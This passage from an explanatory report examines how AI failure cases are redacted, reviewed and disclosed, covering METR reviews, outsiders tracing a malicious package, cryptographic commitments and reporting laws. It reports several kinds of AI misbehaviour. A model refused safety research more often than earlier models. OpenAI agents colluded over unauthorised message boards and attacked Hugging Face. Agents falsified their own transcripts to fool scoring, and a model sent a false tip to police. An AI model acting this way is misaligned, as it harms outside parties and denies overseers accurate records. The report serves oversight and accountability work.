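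Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of those 10 runs involved Mythos 5. They made up 21% of the 43 runs with that model, compared with one run out of 79 for all the other models together. The comparison is rough because the models may not have attempted the same tasks. The rate also does not apply to ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model was running without its usual safeguards.

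Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, from October 2026, gives a written account of unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*. A prompt private warning would have helped the police more than any published transcript, and a developer can give one long before it has decided how to redact the record.

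### Putting a name to the unnamed package

Anthropic's July report did not name the malicious package or the security company whose credentials the package had stolen. Hakan (2026) explains in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, how outsiders identified the package anyway. On 6 September, three days before the transcript came out, someone called Boyd posted in an online group that it was probably "mlflow-ui". He had found it with AI's help and apparently written down his findings about a month earlier.

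Hakan checked this guess against Anthropic's statements in the July report that the package was available for about an hour and that 15 systems had run it. Public statistics showed 19 downloads of mlflow-ui through the standard installer on 18 July. PyPI's public log showed the name of the account that had created the package, and that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes. Neither figure matched exactly, but few packages come so close to the description, and the guess turned out to be right.

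The package also appeared in other public records. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws and malicious packages, draws on a source that had listed all three versions by 18 July, twelve days before Anthropic announced the incident. The people who compiled that source knew the package was malicious, but they may not have known that an AI model had written it.

This was the same kind of matching that identified Governor Weld from his birth date and ZIP code. The number of downloads and the time online are harmless separately, but together they matched one entry in a public log. The match did no obvious damage because PyPI had already removed the package, but it would have been more serious if such details had identified a patient. The holder of a failure case should therefore check dates, durations and counts against public records before publishing even a short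 summary. Hakan points out that this kind of search works only for someone who already has an idea what to look for, but AI tools make it easier to come up with one.

Public logs can also supply details that a company has not published. Wikis keep a history of every edit, and outsiders have used such a history to reconstruct another incident. These logs give outsiders an independent record of what an agent did, which they can compare with the developer's account. But an edit history or a download log contains only the agent's visible actions, not its prompt or chain of thought, so it seldom explains why the agent acted as it did.

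### Registries and the cases nobody sees

Incident registries contain even less detail. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* briefly describes what Mythos 5 reportedly did and whom it affected. Such an entry helps readers find the original reports and count similar events, and it adds little disclosure risk or residual hazard beyond that of the reports it summarises. The Agent Incident Registry similarly keeps to short excerpts. Neither registry gives enough detail for a reader to judge whether Anthropic's July or September explanation is better. If a registry copied the July explanation, its maintainers would have to notice that the company had later changed it to keep the entry current.

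This section can compare only published cases, which weakens every comparison in it. The Mythos 5 incident left traces in a public software repository, and the UK incident left one on a public project page. Anthropic's other two July incidents left no such traces, and the company found that the organisations it could reach had not detected the attacks. If it had said nothing, outsiders might never have heard of those cases.

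What companies find also depends on what they search for. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs but missed a group of transcripts from other runs with internet access. The company found them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and they led it to the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. It found no other incidents as severe. But the scan would have missed a failure that involved no internet connection, such as an agent falsifying its results.

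A company that searches this thoroughly will report more failures than one that doesn't, even if its models are no worse. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor way to compare companies, and using it that way may discourage them from looking for failures.

The same bias affects any judgement about whether publication is safe. Nobody has shown that the Mythos 5 transcript or MALT helped an attacker, but their publishers chose records they considered fit to release. The transcripts with the most personal data or the most dangerous techniques are probably still unpublished, and the lack of known harm from the published ones is weak evidence that releasing the others would be safe.

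## How outsiders check what was withheld

Readers of a redacted case can't tell whether the missing text would have changed their minds. An outsider can help by reading the full version and reporting publicly on what the company removed. METR, the nonprofit behind the MALT transcripts, has done this several times since 2025. Most of its reviews cover risk reports, in which a company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but an outsider could review a transcript the same way.

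### Four criteria for judging redactions

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report assessing the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that help bring about a catastrophe. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) read the unredacted report and judged the redactions by four criteria.

| Criterion | What the reviewer asks | The same question about the hospital's transcript |
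|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the company remove, and how much? | Did the hospital cut a few names or whole lines? |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons good ones? | Do the words labelled "private" really concern a patient? |
| Balance | Does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Would the planted wording help other hospitals more than it would help attackers? |
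| Materiality | Do the redactions affect any point on which the reviewer disagrees with the report? | Would the missing text change the diagnosis? |

Anthropic made five redactions and gave a reason for each in a footnote. It labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted those labels, though it noted that one passage was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added "operational security". METR thought that releasing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat and tell the public little about the risk, except that part of one passage could have been released with little harm. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. In October 2025, METR had reached a similar conclusion about the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report.

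Materiality matters most to a reader because it determines whether they can rely on what the company published. The other criteria help decide whether the company was entitled to remove something.

The criteria cover only text that was originally in the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from the reviewers in private, and METR did not judge whether each answer belonged in the public version. Some of these answers were important. For example, METR had criticised Anthropic for not explaining why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research more often than earlier models did, but dropped the criticism after Anthropic explained the cause privately. Readers still don't know what that explanation was.

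Anthropic also improved its draft report in response to METR's comments, and METR withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR listed the withdrawn criticisms in an appendix, so readers can see what changed.

### When the main evidence is missing

In November 2026 Anthropic withheld much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

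Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and the redactions may be in the public interest if a faster race is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. METR told readers that the redactions were material and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

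Readers can still learn something from the evidence that is published. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used an index of benchmark scores to estimate that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. These figures support the claim that progress has sped up, but they don't establish by how much. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

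To be more confident than that, a reader has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. There is some reason to trust it, since METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR had a stronger case than the one it could publish. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. A second opinion would help most with ambiguous evidence like this, but no other outsider can give one.

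The redactions also make it harder to interpret what METR did not find. Mowshowitz lists as one of the central conclusions that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see where METR looked.

A company can also mislead readers without a visible redaction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

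This difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for such acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Readers can see that text is missing when a company blacks it out, but if the company replaces a doubtful sentence with a confident one, only someone who has read both versions will notice.

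### Redaction summary statements

METR now begins many of its reports with a redaction summary statement, in which it tells readers whether the company removed anything important. In the statement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, METR says that none of them redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

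The statement is more useful if it also describes the company's rights. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusion. If they had not described Anthropic's rights, a reader would not know whether the company had chosen not to redact anything or had no power to do so.

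A list of what the company removed is even more useful. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato posted one in an online discussion. The removed material included details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. A researcher who studies chains of thought would learn from the list that longer extracts exist and could ask for them.

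These statements cover only what was important to the reviewer's conclusions. Suppose a reviewer of the hospital's transcript wants to know why the assistant obeyed the form. The reviewer could truthfully call the access settings of the clinic's folder unimportant, even if another hospital mainly wants to know why the assistant could open the folder.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR used the same kind of statement after a real failure. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Under a form of supervised access, they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits and read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts with the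 chains of thought intact.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI also set the period to be studied, 26 June to 13 July, although Wijk and colleagues note that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept compromising its own systems after 13 July. The lack of findings on these matters is not evidence that there were no problems.

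The investigators also couldn't run the internal research model behind roughly 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. So they couldn't test an explanation by re-running the model from an edited transcript, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The public version has only the thirty that OpenAI allowed, and curly braces mark the passages that the investigators paraphrased instead. Inside the braces, angle brackets mark words whose meaning they were unsure of. If the hospital used this system, line 4 of its transcript might read:

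{The form asks me to email the list, and <this appears to be a clinic rule>}

The marks let readers separate the model's words from the investigators', which matters because a paraphrase can change the diagnosis. "I believe this is a clinic rule" suggests that the form deceived the assistant, while "I will treat this as a clinic rule" suggests that the assistant may have been looking for an excuse. If the original was a fragment such as "form says send, clinic rule, ok", either paraphrase would be too precise. Wijk and colleagues left out one excerpt because they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

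Other notes in the report show where OpenAI removed figures, part of an agent's name, or details of how it trained the research model. In one place, the investigators say that an estimate of lost records is probably too high and that OpenAI redacted their reasons. The summary statement on the first page says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, apart from the redactions the report points out.

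### Complete records and accurate records

An outsider who reads unredacted transcripts may still have received the wrong ones. On the first visit, OpenAI selected about 80 transcripts for the investigators, and then about 200 more. The investigators told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from this set.

The investigators then tested how much was missing. The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board, and complete transcripts would have included the author of each one. On their second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators found the author in the transcripts for only three. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity, and invited the investigators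 back.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to gather nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. They believe that well over 95% of the messages came from agents in the collection. With one message unmatched in a sample of 100, the true share could still be as low as about 95%, far above the earlier 30%.

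Anyone with two independent records of the same events can run this test. The hospital's email server, for instance, has its own list of sent messages, so a reviewer could sample the assistant's emails from the server and check that each one appears in a transcript.

The investigators did not discover that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts until the third visit, when they had the fuller collection. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated. The falsified parts they found were small, obvious experiments, and the reasoning in the transcripts suggests that the agents wanted to fool the test's automated scoring rather than people. But the search missed some cases, and the investigators can't rule out subtler falsification.

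OpenAI had told the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign otherwise, but unredacted transcripts can still be false. Supervised access shows outsiders what the company has on file. If an agent altered the file as it was being written, both the outsiders and the company will be misled. An October 2026 post summarised in METR's *Updates* argues that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems.

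Outside records also provide some protection. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts matched this. The investigators had to estimate when each action took place, so they asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found that their estimates were within a few minutes.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that took a while to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying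 but say they might not have noticed if it had. Their account of what individual agents did is therefore less certain than their count of how many took part, though the count may also contain errors.

### The terms of access

These investigations depend on the company's goodwill. It chooses whom to invite, agrees to the questions, supplies the data and edits the result. Brinsa complains that in November the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz would also have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the assessment. He suggests that Congress should demand the full report, so that the company would no longer decide what to withhold.

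Cotra (2026) makes a more general objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so evaluators can't check a company's claims against a standard. If evaluators judge the evidence privately, other researchers can't learn from it and a standard will never develop. Cotra wrote this a month after the Hugging Face report, which she had worked on, and was speaking for herself rather than for METR.

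Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their conclusions, and they point out that OpenAI answered questions freely and twice invited them back to see more data. If they had refused these terms, the public would have had only OpenAI's own account.

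This seems a reasonable arrangement for a voluntary investigation, but it creates pressure towards leniency, so findings that embarrass the company are more convincing than reassuring ones. Readers have little reason to discount the report's account of hundreds of agents knowingly joining an attack, but they may have more reason to discount its praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

The terms seem to be improving. In March 2026 Anthropic could veto METR's review outright, though METR hoped to limit that right to redactions in future. By October the company had begun giving METR staff what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see that material and share their evidence and reasoning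 instead. The November assessment was part of this arrangement, which shows that deeper access does not necessarily give the public more evidence.

Giving outsiders access also creates another place where secrets can leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The precaution is sensible, since METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's systems in the other. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A hospital that opened its transcripts to reviewers would have to consider how well they could protect forty patients' details.

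### Marking redactions and proving that a file is unchanged

A publisher can make a redacted case easier to check before outside review begins. Anthropic's footnotes in the Opus 4.6 report are a good start because they mark each gap and explain it. For a long transcript, short codes would be more practical than footnotes, and the hospital might use one code for each reason to withhold something.

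| Line | What the public sees | Code | Does the gap affect the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [two paragraphs of the vendor's instructions removed] | Trade secret | Possibly |
| 2 | [name], [date of birth], asks for a new date | Private data | No |
| 3 | [hidden text, about thirty words, posing as a clinic rule] | Attack material | Yes |
| 6 | [appointments of forty patients removed] | Private data | No |

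The last column records whether each gap is claimed to affect the diagnosis, and a reviewer with access to the original can test that claim. The codes also let readers object to particular decisions, such as the hospital wrongly labelling the patient's message a trade secret. If most of the gaps that affect the diagnosis were coded as trade secrets, readers would know that the vendor's secrecy, rather than patient privacy, was the main obstacle to understanding the failure.

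Labels can't prove that the full transcript still exists in its original form, because a company that expects an audit could edit the file first. A cryptographic commitment makes such edits detectable. The hospital puts the complete transcript through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of digits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even a comma gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The hospital publishes the string with the redacted case and keeps the full file. An auditor can later repeat the calculation on the restricted file and confirm that it hasn't changed if the result matches the published string.

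The simple version has a weakness. Suppose the hospital publishes everything except the patient's illness. A reader could put each of several thousand illnesses into the gap in turn and calculate the string every time until one matched. The hospital should therefore add a long random number to the file before the calculation:

commitment = H(random number, transcript)

H is the hash function. The hospital shows the random number only to the auditor, so other readers can't use the hash to confirm guesses about what was withheld.

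If the hospital makes a separate commitment for each line, it can also prove to people who will never see the full transcript that a published line is unaltered. To do this for line 5, it releases the random number for that line, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The other seven lines stay secret. The list of eight commitments also fixes the number of lines, so the hospital can't later drop one unnoticed.

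A commitment shows only that the file has not changed since the hospital made the commitment. If OpenAI had made commitments after the false entries were already in its transcripts, they would not have exposed those entries. A commitment also can't show that a company has included every relevant transcript. The holder should therefore make a commitment automatically for every episode as it records it, not only for the failures. An auditor could then ask for any episode by number, and a missing file would be obvious.

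### Using a model to check for over-redaction

Reviewers like METR's can examine five redactions in a report, but a transcript with 1,881 actions might have hundreds. Anthropic has used its own model, Claude, to check for over-redaction, which means removing text that could safely have stayed. This check is cheap and doesn't require the company to show the redacted material to another person.

A model's review of what a company withheld is much weaker evidence than an outside review, because the company writes the model's instructions, chooses what to show it and decides whether to act on the answer. The Hugging Face investigation also gives a reason to doubt the model's judgement. If GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reading about, a model that reads a company's reasons for secrecy may accept those too easily.

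A company could measure how well a model catches needless redactions by adding some, such as a deleted weekday, and counting how many the model objects to. It could also publish the model's instructions and the outcome. If Claude objected to thirty of a hundred redactions and the company restored the text in two cases, readers would want to know both numbers.

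## What practitioners report and what reporting schemes require

Security teams routinely redact incident reports. After a cyberattack, they often write up what happened so that other organisations can recognise the same attacker. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 people who share such reports at five organisations, then tested how well AI models could redact them.

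### Redacting reports of cyberattacks

The survey had eleven multiple-choice questions, and respondents could choose several answers to each. When asked about their biggest problems in sharing, 17 of the 18 respondents chose making sure that a report does not expose private information. No more than seven chose any other problem. Six chose recipients passing a report on without permission.

The result is lopsided enough to take seriously, but it comes from a small group. Respondents chose from options the researchers had written. Colleagues at the same organisation probably follow the same policy, so the survey contains fewer than 18 independent opinions. It also left out organisations that share nothing because they consider the risk too great. The answers don't show how often private details slip into reports or how many useful reports are never shared.

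For the experiment, Vasan and colleagues needed reports that still identified the victim, which companies almost never release. They took five published reports of real attacks, averaging about 5,400 words, and planted an invented victim's details in each, including names, email addresses, machine names and internal network addresses. They used one report to refine their instructions and tested three models on the other four, which contained 92 planted values. They also planted ten descriptive phrases that gave the victim's industry, size or region.

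The models had to work out who owned each detail. A victim's machine name has to be removed, but an attacker's may be the reason for publishing the report, and the two can look identical. Each model did the task twice, once with instructions to put the victim's privacy first and once with instructions to keep the report useful.

| Model | Priority | Planted values missed, of 92 | Other values wrongly removed | Descriptive phrases removed, of 10 |
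|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Privacy | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Privacy | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| GLM 5.2 | Privacy | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Usefulness | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Usefulness | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | Usefulness | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Vasan and colleagues conclude that models remove too much when told to prioritize privacy and leak private data when told to prioritize usefulness. The results clearly show the leaks, but GPT-5.5 alone made 50 of the 62 wrong removals under the privacy instructions. The usefulness instructions also didn't reliably preserve useful text. Under them, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked more and wrongly removed twelve values, compared with only one under the privacy instructions.

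The descriptive phrases may matter more than the names, because phrases like these could still identify the ferry pilot. GLM 5.2 left nine of the ten phrases in place when it prioritized usefulness.

All three models also kept the same three internal network addresses when they prioritized usefulness. These addresses identify parts of the victim's network, but they can also show the route the attacker took. The hospital has the same problem with line 4 of its transcript, where the patient's illness is part of the explanation. Vasan and colleagues argue that a better model won't settle such cases, and that the publisher needs a written policy on which details a report must keep and which it can omit.

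The experiment only counted values. Nobody tried to identify the invented victims from the redacted reports or checked whether a defender could still use those reports. The score treats removing a stock phrase and removing the attacker's server address as equally bad. No human analyst did the same task, so the models may be better or worse than the staff who do this work now.

Practitioners seem torn about handing redaction to AI. In the survey, 14 of the 18 respondents thought AI could help find and remove private information, and 14 lacked confidence that it would carry out sharing tasks correctly, so at least ten held both views. Sending an unredacted report to an outside AI company also discloses the details that the publisher wants to protect. An organisation can avoid this by running GLM 5.2 on its own computers, and that model redacted about as well as the other two overall.

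### What researchers do with published attacks

A published attack can influence other people's research for years. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets, 12 of whom had created their own and 10 of whom had reused existing ones.

Participants who reused a dataset usually also adopted its definition of harm. Two complained that popular collections were repetitive, with many prompts rewording the same request. Another deleted 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with the labels. He could do that only because he had the text, not just a count of each type, which is a reason to publish sanitized cases alongside any totals. A publisher can also help by explaining how it chose and labelled its cases.

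Nineteen of the 22 studied single messages, though some participants said that longer conversations can expose failures that single messages do not. Transcripts of agent failures could fill part of that gap, since agents often go wrong over many steps.

One participant warned that a successful jailbreak may produce invented or useless instructions. The label "harmful" is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an output would be if published, and a publisher that withholds everything with that label will withhold some harmless material.

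Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed mostly academics. They invited 76 people, and 15 of the 22 who accepted were PhD students. Three of the 16 people invited from industry took part. The researchers recruited through public datasets and papers, so the interviews can't be used to explain why other researchers keep their data private. They also excluded work on security exploits and code generation, where many agent failures occur. The interviewers asked about specific published work to discourage idealised answers, but they did not watch anyone make these decisions.

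One participant's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models after the company flagged the lab's tests as a breach of its terms. Publishing a failure case is of limited use if companies ban the people who try to reproduce it.

### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), exists to get such warnings to everyone. It works as follows:

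1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker writes an account of something that went wrong, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the account and look for urgent hazards. They may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of the report and keeps no copy. Analysts remove the names of people and companies and blur dates, times and other telling details.
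4. The analysts code the account by type of event and can add it to a public database. They send alerts to whoever can fix the hazard, and a monthly newsletter reprints instructive accounts.

Pilots who report to NASA get some protection from punishment as well as anonymity. NASA can't punish pilots, and the FAA has agreed not to use the reports against the people who write them. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The FAA's promise does not cover crimes or accidents.

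Nobody can follow up with the reporter once the identification strip is gone, and NASA does not verify most accounts. Because reporting is voluntary, the database can't show how often anything happens.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives around 100,000 reports a year, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter. That is good evidence that aviation workers trust it. The evidence that it prevents crashes is weaker. Its alerts have led to corrections of confusing charts and airport markings, and flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning systems have improved too. Nobody appears to have compared otherwise similar airlines with and without such a system.

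AI laboratories could copy aviation reporting's independent recipient and protection from punishment, which would help employees report failures that their company would rather not discuss. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, compared with thousands of flights a day. In the Mythos 5 case, outsiders identified the package from a few harmless-looking details. A pilot also chooses what to put in a short account, whereas a transcript contains whatever the system logged, including facts about other people.

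### Limiting who may receive a report

Security teams often restrict who can read a report rather than edit its text. In Vasan and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 18 practitioners shared reports through private channels such as email, and ten used dedicated sharing platforms. Many teams label what they send using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A recipient who wants to pass a labelled report further has to ask the sender first.

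| Label | Who may receive the report | What the hospital might share |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients | The exact planted instruction, with the engineer who is fixing the assistant |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The transcript without patient data, with the vendor's security team |
| Amber | Those people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | A warning that the vendor can pass to other hospitals |
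| Green | The wider community, but not through public channels | A description of the technique, for hospital security staff |
| Clear | Anyone | A summary on the hospital's website |

The labels suit attack material particularly well, because engineers can get the exact wording while most potential attackers can't. They do little to protect private data, since a red label doesn't give a hospital the right to tell anyone about a patient's illness.

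A label is also much weaker than licensed access. It relies on trust rather than a contract, and a recipient who ignores it risks little more than being left out next time. Restricting who can read a report also prevents outsiders from correcting a wrong diagnosis in it. The protocol's popularity suggests that it is easy to use, but there seems to be no controlled evidence that it reduces leaks or attacks.

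### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw first tells the vendor privately. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if many vendors have the same flaw, the finder can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The vendor reproduces the flaw and prepares a fix, and the two sides agree on a date to publish a description of the flaw. The description usually includes an identifying number from a public catalogue, so that everyone can tell which flaw a fix addresses.

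A publication deadline keeps the vendor from stalling. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the vendor produces a fix in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days before releasing technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

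Withholding details until a publication deadline protects users while the vendor works on a fix, but it leaves other defenders uninformed for weeks or months. This scheme has better evidence than the other two. Studies of software flaws suggest that the prospect of publication makes vendors patch faster, though publication can also attract attacks. Vendors took 52 days on average to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of that improvement the deadline caused.

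Some AI failures fit the disclosure process well. The researchers who found EchoLeak told Microsoft in early 2025 and published in June, after the company had repaired Copilot on its own servers. The process works less well for models' tendency to follow instructions in the documents they read, a problem that affects many vendors' models and that none of them can fully fix. It is also designed for cases where the finder and the vendor are different parties, so no outsider sets a deadline when a laboratory discovers that its own model has behaved recklessly.

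### Proposals for AI

In 2025 a group of AI and security researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws. Reporters would state which system and version failed, when and in what context, how to reproduce the failure, which of the developer's policies it violated, and who might be harmed. The group also wanted legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, and a centre that would forward each report to all the developers with the same problem. The form would make cases easier to compare. It would also have a separate field for the steps to reproduce a failure, so a publisher could withhold those steps and release the rest.

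*No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) had already suggested that companies send their red-teaming results to a central body, along with records of what they had done about the problems. It also suggested letting independent observers file voluntary reports.

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have such centres. When a member reports an attack, the centre warns the other members, leaving out the reporting member's name if asked. An AI centre could let the hospital alert others without publishing anything. But these centres were designed for attacks, so an assistant that alters a dose with no attacker involved might seem outside their scope. Small clinics that aren't members also wouldn't receive the warnings.

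Experts broadly favour more sharing. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects, placing information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some contributors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but incident sharing is not among the recommendations they list as good for their business. The ranking is evidence of what specialists want, though none of them had a working AI centre to judge by.

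### What the law requires

Laws now require the largest AI developers to report some incidents to authorities. The European Union's AI Act covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois have each enacted an incident-reporting law. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

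| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Serious harm to people, their rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type | No automatic publication |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | A yearly summary of anonymised information, starting in 2027 |
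| New York's RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours | An annual report from a new state office |

Under the European code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which must keep them confidential. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as some medical ones, but the rules for those systems don't apply yet.

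California requires very little detail in an incident report. The developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use, but doesn't have to provide a transcript. If someone's life may be in immediate danger, the developer must alert law enforcement or a similar authority within a day, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

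The public sees even less, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. Under the law's reporting section, the state's emergency office must leave trade secrets out of its yearly summary, along with anything that would compromise cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Large developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests too.

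Developers do have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. In California, they may redact these for the same four reasons, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full version for five years. This resembles METR's redaction summary statements, but the company describes its own redactions and no outsider has to read the original. New York also permits redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety. Neither state requires developers to publish transcripts of failures, even in redacted form.

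### Misbehaviour that nobody has to report

California's AI law did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Mission Local, a state official told lawmakers on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the law also did not apply when Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes.

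The explanation lies in how the law defines a critical safety incident. It has four categories:

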